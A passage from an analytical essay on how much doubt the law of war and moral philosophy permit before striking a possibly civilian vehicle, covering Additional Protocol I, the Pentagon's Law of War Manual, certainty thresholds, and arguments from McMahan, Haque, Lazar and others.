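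The evidence for training is better, though none of it comes from real strikes. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge, 2019), 290 graduate students played a computer game that taught them to recognise confirmation bias and other errors. Some played it before working on a business case that invited confirmation bias, and others played it afterwards. Those who had already played were 29% less likely to choose the inferior answer that confirmed their first idea. The result is more impressive because the students did not know the case was connected to the training. But they were not under fire, and they had time to reread the case.

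After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy set up a research programme on decisions under stress. One result, described by Morrison, Kelly and colleagues in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, was a set of displays designed around the way experts recognise situations. In simulated coastal encounters, eight experienced Navy teams identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive action against imminent threats when they used the new displays. But a crew that defends itself more readily is not necessarily better at avoiding attacks on airliners.

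Better feedback would address a more basic problem, as the military has long known. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2010) announced a page on a classified network where units could share lessons from incidents and near misses. The department's August 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm went much further. It provided for a new centre of expertise, common records of incidents, and teams to challenge assumptions before a strike. It also ordered a review of training for image analysts, as part of an effort to reduce cognitive bias.

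In 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department cut the programme back and moved to close the centre, although Congress had written the centre into law. The programme had run for less than three years, too short to show whether it reduced mistakes. The cuts also left fewer people to find out whom a strike had killed, and crews have little chance to learn from their errors without that information.

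## How much doubt the law allows

The Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm rested largely on policy, so a new defence secretary could cut it back, but no secretary can repeal the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians. The law is much less clear about how sure a commander must be that the people in a vehicle are not civilians.

### The treaty rules

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that governs wars between states. Article 50(1) contains the presumption of civilian status, which requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian.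 A step is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

Article 50(1) covers the three people in the van. It is less clear whether Article 52(3) covers the van itself. In *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, read Article 52(3) as excluding means of transport because these are not devoted solely to civilian use. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt and Schauss think doubt can protect other objects too. The disagreement matters little here, because a missile that hits the van will also hit the people inside.

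More than 170 states have ratified the Protocol, including Britain and France, but the United States and Israel have not. The Protocol also does not govern wars between a state and an armed group, such as those in Afghanistan in 2010 and Syria in 2019. In those cases the relevant rules are customary law, which states follow because they believe they are legally obliged to. The United States accepts a customary duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets, according to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025).

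Lawyers disagree about whether the presumption is also customary law. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law on cyber operations, concludes that it is, at least for people. Nasu and Watts call the question unsettled, partly because states rarely reveal how they choose targets or what legal reasons they have.

### The Pentagon changes its position

Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. According to the 2015 edition, such a presumption might require more certainty than is realistic in war and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Scholars and members of Congress objected, and on 31 July 2023 the department reversed its position. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The department's general counsel,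 Caroline Krass, called this a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, though she noted that the Manual does not necessarily reflect the view of the whole US government.

According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), the new text still allows commanders to attack "even if they have some doubt", provided that they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. Good faith requires an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. The Manual sets no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time available, the risk to civilians if the commander is wrong, the risk to friendly troops, and the military advantage of the attack. Speculation is never enough, and the Manual gives the example of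 treating someone as a target merely for being a man of military age.

Nasu and Watts object that the Protocol's rule applies only once there is doubt, whereas under the Manual soldiers are to start by assuming that everyone is protected. They fear that this assumption will make soldiers hesitate and make it easier for critics to accuse them of unlawful killing. They also argue that the Protocol's drafters chose to write that a person whose status is in doubt shall be "considered" a civilian, not "presumed" one, to avoid a courtroom rule that soldiers could not apply. But in a commentary that Schmitt and Schauss cite, three participants in the negotiations found no difference in meaning between the two words.

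Dunlap (2023) argues in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* that the change could endanger both civilians and warfighters. The practical effect may be smaller than either side expects. A soldier who sees a tank firing immediately has the necessary information, so the presumption no longer applies. Michael Meier, a legal adviser to the Army, said that the presumption already reflected US practice, but another contributor to Articles of War questioned his evidence.

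The department does not appear to have revised the passage since 2023, but Hegseth has replaced the top Army, Navy and Air Force lawyers who would apply it. Human Rights Watch criticises him for this in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026). In August 2026 the department told Congress that it had "a strong record of compliance with the law of war", which Human Rights Watch disputes in *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). Zahn's *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) found that the military had not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

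### Why the law has to allow some doubt

Taken literally, "in case of doubt" would forbid an attack if there were any doubt at all. Schmitt and Schauss reject this reading because states have never fought that way. It would rule out almost every attack on an enemy who wears no uniform. *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, by a military lawyer in Articles of War, says that doubt almost always exists in targeting.

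The legal effect of doubt depends on how serious it is. According to a 1987 commentary published by the International Committee of the Red Cross and quoted by Voss, planners with "only slight doubt" must ask for more information and, if necessary, order more reconnaissance. If their doubt is greater, they may not attack. A commander can therefore be sure enough to attack and still have to make any further checks that are feasible.

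How much doubt forbids an attack is less clear. An attacker may not act on speculation, but under Britain's military manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", and this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The Protocol's drafters did not specify the level of doubt required. They rejected a Belgian and British proposal that would have protected a person until there were "reasonable grounds" to think he was about to commit a hostile act.

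### A fixed threshold

The law could require the same level of certainty for every attack, such as a 90% probability that the target is lawful. Soldiers could learn this rule easily, and a commander could not weaken it by exaggerating the target's importance.

A fixed threshold of certainty works badly when waiting is dangerous. If a gunner has six seconds and thinks there is an 80% chance that an approaching car is a bomb, a 90% threshold would require him to hold fire. Under the Red Cross's guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, the standard must reflect the certainty that is reasonably achievable, given the urgency and the harm a mistake could do to either side.

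A defender of fixed rules could answer by fixing only a minimum level of certainty. Schmitt and Schauss describe such a proposal by the legal scholar Adil Haque. Under it, an attacker must always have a reasonable belief that the target is a combatant, based on reliable evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence to the contrary. Above that minimum, the certainty required rises as the danger of sparing the target falls. If a soldier sees three armed men who pose no immediate threat, he must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents before he attacks. If they are about to attack a much larger group of people, a reasonable belief is enough. Under this rule the gunner could probably fire at 80%, but he could not fire at 30%, however many soldiers were behind him.

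### The reasonable commander

Many lawyers prefer to ask what a reasonable commander would have done. A group of experts on air and missile warfare said that doubt forbids an attack when it would cause a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances to hold fire. Investigators must judge the commander on the information reasonably available at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* traces this principle, known as the Rendulic rule, to the trial of German generals at Nuremberg after the Second World War.

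One objection to the reasonable commander standard is that it is circular. A commander who asks how much doubt is too much learns only that it is the amount that would stop a reasonable commander. The military lawyer in Articles of War complains of a similar problem with the new Manual, because lawyers must tell commanders to presume that a target is civilian but can't say how much certainty overcomes the presumption.

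Courts judge whether drivers and doctors acted reasonably without setting a numerical threshold, partly by looking at what competent people do. Investigators can do the same. In the Uruzgan case, a military lawyer in Kandahar watched the same video as the drone crew and saw no hostile intent, which is evidence that the crew's reading was not the only reasonable one. But this method is less useful if the whole profession shares a bad habit, such as treating prayer as a sign that someone is Taliban.

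The standard also protects civilians only if it is objective. Geoffrey Corn, a former Army lawyer, has argued that one could read the Manual's "good faith" test as purely subjective, so that an honest but foolish belief would be enough. Voss prefers to read the test as requiring an honest and reasonable belief. This reading fits the text better because the Manual lists the circumstances that make an assessment reasonable.

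Corn has tried to make reasonableness more definite by borrowing standards of proof from American law. In his scheme, as Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, a reasonable suspicion is enough to attack what looks like an enemy soldier or tank in a conventional battle. To attack civilians for taking part in the fighting, a commander must think it more likely than not that they are doing so. Attacking unconventional targets far from active fighting requires clear and convincing evidence.

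### The sliding standard

Schmitt and Schauss themselves argue that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the law tolerates. They express this as a formula, under which an attack is lawful if:

value of the intended effect × probability of achieving it > value of the civilian harm × probability of causing it

The probability of achieving the desired military effect is the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, multiplied by the chance that the weapon will kill or damage it and the chance that this will produce the effect. The probability of civilian harm is the chance that the attacker has misidentified the target, multiplied by the chance that the weapon will kill or damage it.

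The formula is simpler for the van because a missile is as likely to kill civilians inside it as attackers, so that probability cancels out. Suppose also that killing attackers would certainly protect the soldiers. The odds that the van is hostile then have to exceed the value of avoiding civilian harm divided by the value of stopping the attackers. If the two values are equal, the probability that the van is hostile must be above 50%. If stopping the attackers is worth four times as much as avoiding the civilian harm, the threshold falls to 20%. If it is worth only a quarter as much, perhaps because the van is carrying low-ranking fighters away from the raid, the threshold rises to 80%.

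This is also the formula's main weakness. If a target is worth 99 times as much as the civilian harm, a commander could attack someone who had only slightly more than a 1% chance of being that target. The presumption of civilian status would then give almost no protection to anyone soldiers mistook for an important enemy. The formula also resembles the proportionality rule, but that rule covers incidental harm, and the people in the van would be the target.

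Schmitt and Schauss reply that the whole law of war balances military necessity against humanity, and that states and the Red Cross already consider the stakes when they discuss doubt. Schmitt and Schauss would still forbid attacks based on speculation. They offer the formula as a way to think about the problem and don't expect commanders to calculate it.

Their reply is a good argument for letting the stakes affect how much certainty a commander needs, but a weaker one for attacking people who are probably civilians. The Pentagon's Manual requires an honest belief that the target is a military objective, and a commander who thinks the van is probably carrying a family can hardly hold that belief. According to Articles of War's *Redefining Doubt*, Schmitt himself later wrote that an attacker has an affirmative obligation to conclude that the target is a military objective. A sliding standard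 with a minimum above even odds would fit these statements better than the formula alone.

### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

The US government also sets standards of certainty for its forces as policy. "Reasonable certainty", the test for positive identification in Uruzgan, dates from the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Schmitt and Schauss think the word "positive" misleads soldiers by suggesting a fixed legal threshold.

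According to Voss, the officer with authority to approve the 2021 Kabul strike heard that the cell was "beyond reasonably certain" that the white Corolla matched the threat. A stricter standard might not have saved Zemari Ahmadi and his family, because the people applying it were wrongly confident that the car was a threat.

In 2013 President Obama adopted the higher standard of "near certainty" for counter-terrorism strikes outside the United States and away from active battlefields. The standard then applied in countries such as Yemen and Somalia, but not in Afghanistan. Officials had to be nearly certain of the target and nearly certain that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The second requirement was much stricter than the law, since the proportionality rule permits some civilian deaths.

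President Trump loosened these rules in 2017. The New York Times later reported that in some countries his rules required only reasonable certainty that a strike would not harm civilian men, but near certainty for women and children. President Biden restored the near-certainty requirement on both points in 2022, except in Iraq and Syria, and the second Trump administration relaxed Biden's limits in early 2025.

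The public record does not make clear how certain American forces must be before a counter-terrorism strike in 2026. U.S. Africa Command says its own practice is to strike only with near certainty about the target's identity, but other commands may work differently, and rules of engagement for particular operations are often secret. Those rules cannot permit an attack that the law of war forbids.

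### Applying the standards to the van

The table shows whether each standard would allow the commander to strike the van if there were no time for further checks. It uses the three probabilities calculated earlier, which are 38% for an ordinary night and 77% or 93% for the raid, depending on whether the curfew and headlight cues overlap. Most of the standards have no official percentage, so several of the answers depend on judgement.

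| Standard | 38% hostile | 77% hostile | 93% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt at all | No | No | No |
| Fixed threshold of 90% | No | No | Yes |
| Corn: more likely than not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pentagon Manual: honest and reasonable belief | No | Arguable | Probably |
| Schmitt and Schauss: stopping attackers must be worth more than this multiple of the civilian harm | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Reasonable certainty | No | Doubtful | Probably |
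| Near certainty | No | No | Doubtful |

The formula is the only standard in the table that might allow a strike at 38%. If the commander expected the attackers to kill ten soldiers and valued each soldier's life the same as a civilian's, the multiple would be more than three and the formula would allow the strike.

However, the commander has about a minute to give a second warning. The Manual lists, among possible precautions, messages that prompt a reaction and so help to show whether a target is military. Of 100 vans that each have a 93% chance of being hostile, about seven would be civilian, and if civilians respond as in the earlier example, the warning would spare about six of them. A commander who skipped it without a good reason could comply with the presumption of civilian status and still breach the duty to verify.

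### Lawful attacks that kill civilians

Suppose 100 commanders face such vans, none has time for a warning, and all strike. About seven will kill civilians. If each commander made every feasible check and reasonably believed the van was hostile, none of the seven broke the law. Under the British manual, a commander who makes reasonable efforts to gather intelligence, reviews it, and concludes in good faith that the target is military does not automatically violate the rule of distinction if the target turns out to be civilian.

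The law also sets a higher standard for people who can see more. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of an infantryman in a trench, who can tell that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, and a pilot overhead, who cannot. The pilot may lawfully fire where the infantryman may not. For the same reason, a commander who has heard only that the van "ignored a warning" may be acting lawfully in ordering a strike, even if a sensor operator saw that the warning shot landed too late for the driver to react.

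### Verification before the van appears

If investigators look only at the person who gave the order, poor intelligence can excuse a mistake, as poor video did after the Gaza beach strike. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, argues that the duty to verify extends to the intelligence behind the decision. Commanders can't know every target personally, but the 1987 commentary says they are no less responsible for that, and requires "a serious check" of the information's accuracy. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes tribunal said a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence.

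The same bombing campaign shows why a last-minute check may not be enough. NATO hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because none of the databases used to verify targets gave the embassy's correct location, so checking the target against them would not have revealed the mistake.

The wording of an assessment can also mislead. Under US intelligence standards, an analyst may call something "likely" if its probability is as low as 55%. A commander who takes "likely hostile" to mean "reasonably certain" could therefore treat a 55% probability as permission to attack. Voss also describes a "best guess" habit, in which analysts either fully accept or fully reject uncertain information. After two or three such steps, a report may no longer show the original doubt.

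Voss recommends asking which other identifications would fit the evidence, then looking for information that would support or refute them. In the van case, the analyst would have to consider that the van might be carrying a family home, and might then ask whether local people drive without headlights after curfew. Nobody could find that out in two minutes, but someone could have asked weeks earlier. Voss notes that commanders' lists of intelligence priorities rarely include civilian life, so analysts collect less information about it.

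Militaries always want more intelligence than they can collect, and in a large war many requests for it will go unanswered. The law requires only what is feasible, so it cannot demand a study of every village's driving habits. A force that has raided the same district for months has less excuse for not knowing how people there drive.

The text of the Protocol also limits the duty to verify to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. Whether they may leave the checking to a machine is a separate dispute, but those words may not cover even a human analyst. If an analyst carelessly reports that the van belongs to a known fighter, and the commander has no reason to doubt it, the strike may kill a family without either person breaching the duty.

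## When killing under uncertainty is morally permitted

A careless report can lead a commander to kill a family without anyone breaking the law, but the family has still been wronged. Philosophers ask separately whether such a strike was right given all the facts, whether the commander's evidence justified it, and whether the commander deserves blame.

Whether a strike was right given the facts, whether the evidence justified it, and whether the commander is to blame can have different answers. Suppose a commander strikes the van at a 93% probability that it is hostile, and kills a family. The strike was wrong given the facts, but the evidence may have justified it and the commander may deserve no blame. Another commander strikes at 13%, out of impatience, and happens to kill three attackers. That strike was right given the facts, but the evidence did not justify it and the commander was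 reckless. In *Risky Killing* (2017), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a demolition worker who blows up a building although she thinks there is an 80% chance that someone is inside. Someone has secretly given her a drug that makes her reckless. Her evidence doesn't justify what she does, but she is probably not to blame.

Philosophers call a justification fact-relative if it depends on what is true, and evidence-relative if it depends on what the evidence supports. The commander can rely only on the evidence, because nobody in the strike cell knows who is in the van. The facts still matter afterwards, for example to whether the survivors are owed an apology or compensation.

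### Who has lost the right not to be killed?

A person is liable to attack if they have lost their right not to be attacked through something they have done or are doing. Jeff McMahan, whose *Killing in War* (2009) is the best-known modern account, holds that people lose this right by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. Killing them must also be necessary to prevent the harm and proportionate to it.

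A civilian who merely looks hostile is not responsible for any such threat. McMahan imagined a harmless man whose identical twin, a murderer, has just escaped from a nearby prison. The man's car breaks down and he knocks at a house to ask for help. The resident, who has heard about the escape, mistakes him for the murderer and attacks him with a knife. The resident's mistake is reasonable, but the man has done nothing to lose his right to life. McMahan thinks the resident may even be liable to defensive force, since the resident is threatening an innocent person.

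Some philosophers reject this conclusion and make the right itself depend on evidence. Bolinger (2019) discusses several versions of this view in *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*. According to Bas van der Vossen, for example, people may use defensive force if they are justified in believing that someone is about to violate another person's rights. If so, a family might have no right against a strike that the evidence supported, which is hard to accept because they did nothing to create that evidence. Helen Frowe takes a middle position. She holds that people may defend themselves on a reasonable belief, but that they still infringe the victim's rights if the belief is false. This fits the van case well because it lets the commander act on good evidence without implying that the family had lost any rights.

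Lazar raised a different problem for McMahan in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010). If slight responsibility for an unjust threat makes someone liable, many civilians who support a war with their work or taxes are liable too. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, many ordinary soldiers are not liable, and even a just war becomes very hard to fight. Underwood, a US Army officer who fought in Baghdad in 2005, defends McMahan's approach in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War* (2019) by making liability partly comparative. He argues that when someone has to suffer harm, it should fall on those most responsible for the situation. Someone with only slight responsibility can then be liable to serious harm if every other way of distributing the harm would be worse.

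A person can therefore be hostile without being liable. On McMahan's account, a villager defending his home against an unjust invasion is hostile to the invaders but not liable. To keep the van example simple, we will assume that the soldiers at the house have a just cause and that anyone coming to attack them is liable.

### A simple threshold

The commander can make two mistakes, which are killing civilians and sparing attackers. Let p be the probability that the van is hostile. The expected moral cost of striking is the probability that the van is civilian multiplied by the cost of killing the people inside. The expected cost of holding fire is p multiplied by the cost of sparing attackers. Striking has the lower expected cost if:

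p × cost of sparing attackers > (1 − p) × cost of killing civilians

Rearranging this gives a condition on the odds:

p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of killing civilians ÷ cost of sparing attackers

The commander should strike only if the odds that the van is hostile exceed the ratio of the harm of killing civilians to the harm of sparing attackers. If the two harms are equal, the probability that the van is hostile has to be above 50%. If killing the civilians is four times as bad as sparing the attackers, the odds have to be better than 4 to 1, which means a probability above 80%. If it is 19 times as bad, the probability has to be above 95%.

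This has the same form as Schmitt and Schauss's legal formula, but it uses how morally bad each outcome is, which can depend on how a death comes about as well as how many people die. Many philosophers think that killing an innocent person is much harder to justify than failing to save one. Bolinger notes that, on the classic view, even saving five innocent people does not justify killing one. If that makes killing more than five times as bad as failing to save, the threshold for killing one person to save one other is above 83%.

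With a ratio of 4, the commander would hold fire at 77% and strike at 93%. These are the two probabilities for the van during the raid, and they differ only in whether civilians who are out after curfew often drive without lights. If they do, an analyst who treats the curfew and the headlights as independent cues would estimate 93% instead of 77%, and that mistake would lead the commander to kill the three people in the van.

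The decision also depends on the ratio. The commander would strike even at 77% if the ratio were below 3.3, and would hold fire even at 93% if it were above 13.3. Nobody can derive a ratio as exact as 3.3 from a moral theory, so the formula is most useful when it gives the same answer for every ratio the commander finds reasonable.

### Three people in the van

A ratio of 4 could mean that the van holds three civilians, that attackers would kill three soldiers, and that killing a civilian is four times as bad as letting a soldier die. If attackers would kill only one soldier, the ratio rises to 12 and the threshold to 92%. If they would kill ten, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the threshold to about 55%.

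Attackers may also have an innocent person with them, such as a child. Suppose the attackers would kill three soldiers if the commander held fire, and killing the child as a side effect would be twice as bad as letting one soldier die. Striking a hostile van would then prevent three units of harm but cause two, for a net benefit of one unit instead of three. This again raises the ratio to 12 and the threshold to 92%.

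### The option to wait

The formula compares striking with holding fire, but the commander can also give the van a second warning. Suppose, as before, that 80% of hostile drivers and 10% of civilians would drive on after a warning. At a 77% probability that the driver is hostile, the commander is not yet permitted to strike. If the van drives on after the second warning, the probability rises to about 96% and a strike becomes permissible. If it stops, the probability drops to about 43%.

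At 93%, the formula seems to permit an immediate strike, but waiting may be better because the warning would spare about six civilian vans in every 100. With a ratio of 4, sparing them is worth as much as stopping about 25 hostile vans. The commander should therefore wait unless the delay would allow more than about a quarter of the hostile vans to reach the soldiers.

This is an example of what philosophers call the necessity constraint. Underwood illustrates it with a victim who can stop a murderer either by killing him or by breaking his arm. If both would certainly work, she may only break his arm. If breaking his arm has a 50% chance of saving her and killing him has a 99% chance, many people think she may kill him. Necessity therefore doesn't require the commander to choose the gentlest option regardless of the danger, but it does require comparing the options as well as asking whether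 93% is high enough.

### Haque's minimum

The legal scholar Adil Haque argues that no amount of danger to soldiers can justify deliberately killing people who are probably civilians. *Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque, 2012) gives the moral argument for the rule he proposes, described earlier in the discussion of the law.

Haque starts from the premises that killing is harder to justify than letting someone die, and that killing civilians intentionally is harder to justify than killing them as a side effect. If a soldier shoots a farmer he has mistaken for a fighter, Haque treats the killing as intentional because the soldier intends to kill that man, even though he does not intend to kill a civilian.

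Haque then criticises what he calls the "Balancing Approach", which lets the required certainty rise and fall with the military and humanitarian stakes. He worries that it permits killing people who are probably innocent. If attackers would kill 30 soldiers, the van holds three people, and every death counts equally, the commander needs only a 9% probability that the van holds attackers. A strike would be permitted even if the van were ten times as likely to hold a family. Counting each civilian killed four times as heavily raises the threshold to 29%, which is still below even odds.

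Haque's rule requires at least a reasonable belief that the target is a combatant, because he concludes that weighing the harm from each possible mistake is not enough. Once that requirement is met, the harm from each mistake matters, but killing counts for more than letting die. Except in rare cases, killing someone who poses no immediate threat requires "conclusive reason" to believe that the person is a combatant.

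In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, Haque applies a version of this rule to a September 2015 strike in which coalition aircraft destroyed the Razzo family's homes in Mosul, killing four people. Analysts had watched the homes for 95 minutes over three days. They saw unarmed men opening a gate for cars, which the coalition later described as "access control". They saw no women or children, and did not find the absence of weapons unusual because fighters often hid them. Haque replies that attackers must look for evidence that is inconsistent with civilian life, and that opening a gate is consistent with it. His standard may be too strict, since very little that a drone can see rules out an innocent explanation. But the evidence should at least be much more common among fighters than among civilians.

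A minimum probability has an obvious drawback in extreme cases. If there is a 30% chance that the van contains a bomb that would kill 1,000 people, Haque's rule forbids a strike even if nothing else can stop the van. His defenders could make an exception for catastrophes, but they would have to say how many deaths count as a catastrophe. They could also accept the result, arguing that soldiers who are allowed to kill probable civilians in an emergency will too often believe they are in one.

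Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, accepts a minimum but would set it by the balance of the evidence rather than by what the soldier believes, so it is enough that the target is more likely than not to be a combatant. She also thinks that Haque counts the difference between killing and letting die twice if he gives it extra weight above the minimum. This objection is not very convincing if the minimum is 50%, because that threshold treats the two mistakes as equally bad and so includes no extra weight for killing. Adding weight above it therefore counts the difference only once.

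Her other objection is stronger. Soldiers owe each other special duties, so it is worse for a commander to let a comrade die than for a passer-by to let a stranger die. If those duties reduced the ratio from 4 to 2, the threshold would fall from 80% to 67%, and the commander could strike at 77%. But these duties do not obviously justify killing other people to fulfil them. Parents have very strong duties to their children, but they may not kill a stranger to get a child a heart transplant.

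### Lazar on risk

Lazar is more sceptical of thresholds. His *In dubious battle* (2018) is about how deontologists should handle doubt. Deontologists believe that some acts, such as killing innocent people, can be wrong even when they produce the best results. Lazar rejects the idea that they should allow killing only above a fixed threshold of certainty, like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt". He thinks they would do better to use decision theory, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability.

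In *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, the philosopher Michael Huemer points out a problem with fixed limits on risk. Two acts can each stay within a limit but together exceed it. Suppose a commander may take up to a 10% risk of killing an innocent person, and attacks three men in separate vehicles, each with an independent 93% chance of being hostile. Each attack carries a 7% risk, which is within the limit, but together they carry about a 20% risk of killing at least one innocent man, which exceeds it. Whether the commander has done wrong should not depend on whether someone describes this as one operation or three. The formula avoids the problem because it adds up the expected harms.

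Many deontologists distrust decision theory because it seems to trade one person's rights against other people's interests. Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that its basic tenets should not put them off. He compares the problem to caring for a plant with yellow leaves, which may have had too much water or too little. The plant will die if the gardener does nothing, and die faster if the gardener acts on the wrong diagnosis. The gardener therefore has to consider how bad each mistake would be as well as which diagnosis is more likely. Likewise, even if a van is 77% likely to be hostile, the commander may still need to spare it. Decision theory can give extra weight to killing the innocent, as the ratio of 4 does, but a large enough benefit on the other side can always outweigh it, so anyone who thinks that some killings are absolutely forbidden will still object.

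Lazar also argues in *Risky Killing* that killing an innocent person is a graver wrong the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that an innocent person would die. In one pair of cases, someone blows up a building to stop a sniper, but the man on the roof turns out to be holding a camera with a long lens. In the first version, she has checked with a telescope and is 99% sure he is the sniper. In the second, she can barely see him and is only 20% sure. Lazar thinks she wrongs him more seriously in the second version, although he is innocent and dies in both.

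Lazar gives two reasons. One is respect, since a person who kills despite a high risk that the victim is innocent shows how little she values the victim's life. The other is security, by which he means being safe from wrongful harm without depending on luck. Someone willing to kill at an 80% risk of innocence would do so in many more situations than someone who accepts at most a 1% risk, so her victims' safety depends more on luck.

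In a 2015 article, Lazar used this principle to defend the protection of civilians:

1. Killing an innocent person is worse the likelier it was that the person would be innocent.
2. In war, killing an innocent civilian is almost always riskier in this sense than killing an innocent soldier.
3. Killing innocent civilians is therefore worse than killing innocent soldiers.
4. Almost all civilians are innocent, and killing an innocent civilian is also worse than killing a liable soldier.
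5. So killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers.

The argument is strongest when soldiers know that they are aiming at civilians. It is weaker for the family in the van, because the commander thinks they are probably attackers. If the probability that they are innocent is 7%, killing them is no riskier in Lazar's sense than killing three soldiers who each have a 7% chance of being innocent.

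The principle can also change the threshold. Lazar rates the wrongness of killing an innocent person at 100 if the killer was certain the victim was innocent, falling steadily to 50 if the killer was certain the victim was liable. Suppose that sparing the attackers is rated 25. If killing the civilians is always rated 100, the threshold is the usual 80%. On Lazar's sliding scale it falls to about 72%, so the commander may strike at 77%. If sparing the attackers is rated 12.5, a quarter of Lazar's lower figure, the threshold is about 82% and the commander must hold fire. Lazar's numbers are only illustrative, and he thinks the true wrongness probably rises more steeply as innocence becomes more likely.

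One objection is that risk affects how much we should blame the killer, not how wrong the killing is. Derek Parfit thought that if a murderer kills someone by playing Russian roulette with him, the number of bullets makes no difference to how wrong the act was. Lazar replies that a victim who survives has clearly been wronged more if the murderer loaded more bullets, and that dying should not cancel that complaint. He adds that the drugged demolition worker has shown the same disrespect as a sober one, though she is probably blameless. But the family of a man killed by mistake may find it odd that his death is a lesser wrong because the killer had good reason to expect someone else.

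Another difficulty is that Lazar measures risk by what the killer sincerely believes. A commander who carelessly treats the curfew and the headlights as independent evidence will sincerely believe that the van is 93% likely to be hostile, when the evidence supports only 77%. On Lazar's view, killing the family then shows less disrespect than it would if the commander had reasoned correctly and struck anyway. Lazar accepts that such a person may also act wrongly by failing to work out what the evidence supports. For a commander with staff and two minutes to spare, that failure may be the more important wrong.

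### How much risk must soldiers accept?

Waiting another minute before firing on the van protects any family inside, but shifts some of the risk to the soldiers. After Israel's war in Gaza in 2008 and 2009, philosophers argued about how much of this risk soldiers must accept. Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, had already argued that when a state does not control an area where terrorists operate among civilians, it should not have to endanger its own soldiers to protect those civilians.

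They reasoned that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", as *Ghosts of Gaza* (2009) quotes them, so the state needs a good reason to risk the soldier's life. They also blamed the terrorists for mixing with civilians, and thought that making soldiers bear the danger would wrongly shift this responsibility to the state. In *Combatants' Life and Human Dignity*, Kasher criticises how the principle of distinction treats combatants' lives.

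Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer answered that giving "our" soldiers priority over "their" civilians was wrong and dangerous, because it eroded the distinction between combatants and non-combatants. They imagined that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had seized an Israeli kibbutz. Israeli soldiers trying to retake it would accept some danger to avoid killing Israelis trapped inside, and Margalit and Walzer held that they should accept the same danger if the people inside were foreigners. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) describes this as treating foreign civilians as if they were citizens of the attacker's state.

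Margalit and Walzer also rejected the argument about control. They replied to Kasher and Yadlin in the New York Review of Books that an army never has effective control of territory it is still attacking. In their example, Hezbollah would control the captured kibbutz, but Israeli soldiers would still have to protect the people inside. In an exchange with Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, they denied that states owe foreigners everything they owe citizens. The United States, for example, should provide health care for its own people but not for Afghans. Their claim covered only people whom an army itself puts in danger.

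The two sides were still arguing seven years later. Walzer (2016) read Kasher and Yadlin as holding that morality cannot require soldiers to take any additional risk in such conditions. Kasher and Yadlin (2016) wrote to clarify their doctrine, and described the central problem it addresses as terrorists who operate from within a population that takes no direct part in terrorism.

That description assumes that the terrorists are there, but the commander in the van case does not know whether there are any. If the van holds only a family, nobody inside has used them as cover and thereby shifted responsibility for their deaths away from the commander. Kasher and Yadlin's argument is therefore weaker here than for a building that certainly contains fighters, though fighters who dress as civilians still deserve some blame for the confusion.

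Haque's rule is more definite than either side's answer. It requires soldiers to take whatever risk is needed to reach the required certainty, or else hold fire. They must also take further precautions unless these would increase their own risk substantially more than they reduced the risk to civilians. At 93% certainty, the second warning cuts the chance of killing a family from about 7% to 0.7%. Haque would require the warning if the delay increased the chance that soldiers die by two percentage points, but not if it increased that chance by 20 points. Walzer and Margalit's test is a useful check on this answer, because a commander who would wait if the family might be fellow citizens can hardly say that waiting is too dangerous when they are foreigners.

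### When the evidence is only a statistic

So far, a probability of 93% has counted the same whatever evidence produced it. A standard thought experiment introduced by the legal scholar Charles Nesson in 1979 casts doubt on this. Twenty-five prisoners are in a yard with a guard. One hides in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. A distant witness sees this but can't tell the prisoners apart. If prosecutors charge one of the 25 at random, the chance that he is guilty is 96%. Most people think a court should not convict him on this evidence, although courts convict people on the word of witnesses who may be less than 96% reliable.

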